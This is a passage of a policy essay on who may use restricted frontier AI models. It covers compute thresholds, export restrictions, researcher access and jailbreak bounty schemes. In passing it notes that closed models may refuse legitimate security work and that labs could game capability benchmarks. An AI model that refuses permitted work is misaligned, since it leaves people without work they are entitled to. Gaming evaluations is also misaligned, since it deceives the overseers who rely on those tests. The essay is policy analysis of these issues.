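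California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training of an existing model. These developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state doesn't approve releases or choose the developers' customers.

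| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | no | no |
| AlphaFold 3 (upper guess) | 6 × 10^22 | no | no |
| Olmo 3, larger version | 1.1 × 10^24 | no | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | no | no |
| GPT-5 (speculative) | 6.6 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 (guess) | 5 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

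Epoch AI estimated most of these figures. Olmo 3 used about a ninth as much compute as the European limit and a ninetieth as much as California's, so nonprofits can build models like it without being subject to these duties. Neither law would cover AlphaFold even if it used far more compute, because both apply only to general-purpose models.

Critics of thresholds can point to Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general capability with little more than half the compute that would trigger the European rule. As training methods improve, more such models will stay below the thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. At MIRI's median estimate of 16-fold a year for followers, the same reduction will take ten months. Distillation lowers the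 compute requirement further.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to cover the developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, who in Pilz and colleagues' framework are usually the largest investors. A developer can also calculate its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. A threshold need not be the only criterion. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it, and both laws provide for updating their definitions.

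This is a good argument for using thresholds to identify leaders, but it applies much less to followers. A threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would soon cover university projects, and one that stays at 10^25 will miss more capable models every year. Trump's executive order avoids this problem by covering models based on their cyber ability instead of their compute. However, officials can apply the test only after training, and outsiders can't check a classified limit. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, also warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that labs could game the benchmarks.

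### People without access

Security workers outside the approved groups have the most immediate complaint. OpenAI said in its announcement of the limited preview, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Meanwhile, attackers can use open-weight models without permission. Even defenders who can buy a closed model may find that it refuses legitimate work. Hugging Face says that open models can do better than commercial ones at cyber defence.

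The effect of being left out depends on how far ahead the restricted model is. By AISI's measure, the best open-weight model of June 2026 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks, so defenders without GPT-5.6 could still use public models, such as GPT-5.5, that were better than those most attackers could download. A two-week delay probably did defenders little harm. A permanent list of approved customers would harm them more, especially small firms and volunteers who maintain widely used software but have no contacts in Washington.

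Foreign users lost more than Americans. Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 on 26 June, but only for organisations in the United States. At the end of the month it was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners, although foreign hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. Rozenshtein adds that a ban covering the weights could have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair its safeguards. Such a ban would also have made it harder for American labs to hire abroad.

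The nationality rule would also have divided university laboratories. A foreign doctoral student in California counts as a foreign national under the regulations unless she has permanent residence, so her American supervisor might have been able to use a model that she could not. The problem that Besiroglu and colleagues described has worsened for academics in general, because the models that most need independent scrutiny are now the least accessible to outsiders.

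Some experts get access by joining a lab. In the same newsletter as Hashim, Celia Ford lists economists and philosophers who had recently left universities for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ball, a former White House adviser, joined OpenAI and argued that one has to be inside to see the decisions that matter. Typical American professors in these subjects earn between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Money is part of the attraction, but Ford thinks access may attract them more.

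She worries that the people best able to criticise the labs will come to depend on them. She concedes that academics have bad incentives too and that lab employees still criticise their employers surprisingly openly. But an employee can rarely publish damaging test results for an unreleased model without the company's consent, so a lab that hires its critics gains some control over what the public learns.

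### Ways for outsiders to study restricted models

Researcher access programmes are the cheapest remedy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given academics free credits for their ordinary services. Researchers can use these credits to study how a public model behaves, but they don't get the weights, the training data or a version without safeguards. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also invited security researchers to report jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs such reporting schemes. This lets outsiders test the filters, though Anthropic decides what counts as a serious finding.

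Anthropic is trying to agree with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score very low on added ability if Anthropic's tests are right. A published scale might have prevented much of the argument in June if someone other than the developer had done the scoring.

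Public evaluators get much closer to restricted models. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release. It also examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. Britain's AISI has run models with their safeguards switched off and published the results. These institutes have the technical staff and security clearances that most universities lack, but they rely on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to help with the tests and a "significant compute allocation" to run them on. The compute is useful, but a public tester would be borrowing it from the company it is testing.

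Subsidised compute lets researchers work without relying on the companies, but it doesn't close the compute gap. An equal share of the National AI Research Resource pilot would have come to about ten H100s, which is plenty for studying Olmo but too little to run K3 comfortably. Even with more public compute, a university couldn't use it to find out what Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 can do, because it doesn't have the weights.

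### Companies or governments as gatekeepers

Opponents of the June restrictions mainly raised concerns about competition. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned two weeks later that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that rapid leapfrogging between labs had driven progress. Investors disliked the uncertainty, and one venture capitalist expected AI companies to lose value if officials could delay their best products. Critics also noted that Chinese developers faced no such delay.

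Officials can also abuse this power. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. This made it hard to believe that Commerce was concerned only about software flaws. The later request to OpenAI suggests that the government was worried about a class of models and not just one company, although it asked OpenAI politely and gave Anthropic a ninety-minute deadline.

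Leaving the decision to companies also has problems. A lab earns money by releasing a model and loses it by waiting, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on people who never bought anything from the lab. It may also favour good customers when choosing partners. Hashim thought it better for the government to act clumsily than not at all. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Shortly before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power, with decisions based on outside testing and safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's objection in June was to the lack of a fair and transparent process, and Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write one.

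The two sides are closer on testing than on the choice of customers. Altman said he didn't object to extensive safety tests but didn't like "the government picking the customers". He has a point. A test can use the same standard for every developer, but nobody published the criteria officials used to accept about 20 partners for GPT-5.6. Such a list also rewards companies for lobbying.

Governments know some things about customers that companies don't. Anthropic says Chinese developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, and an intelligence agency may be better able than a company to recognise the organisations behind them. This is a reason for officials to tell labs whom to refuse, with some way for those refused to appeal, but it is a much weaker reason to require government approval for every hospital, bank and university that asks to use the model.
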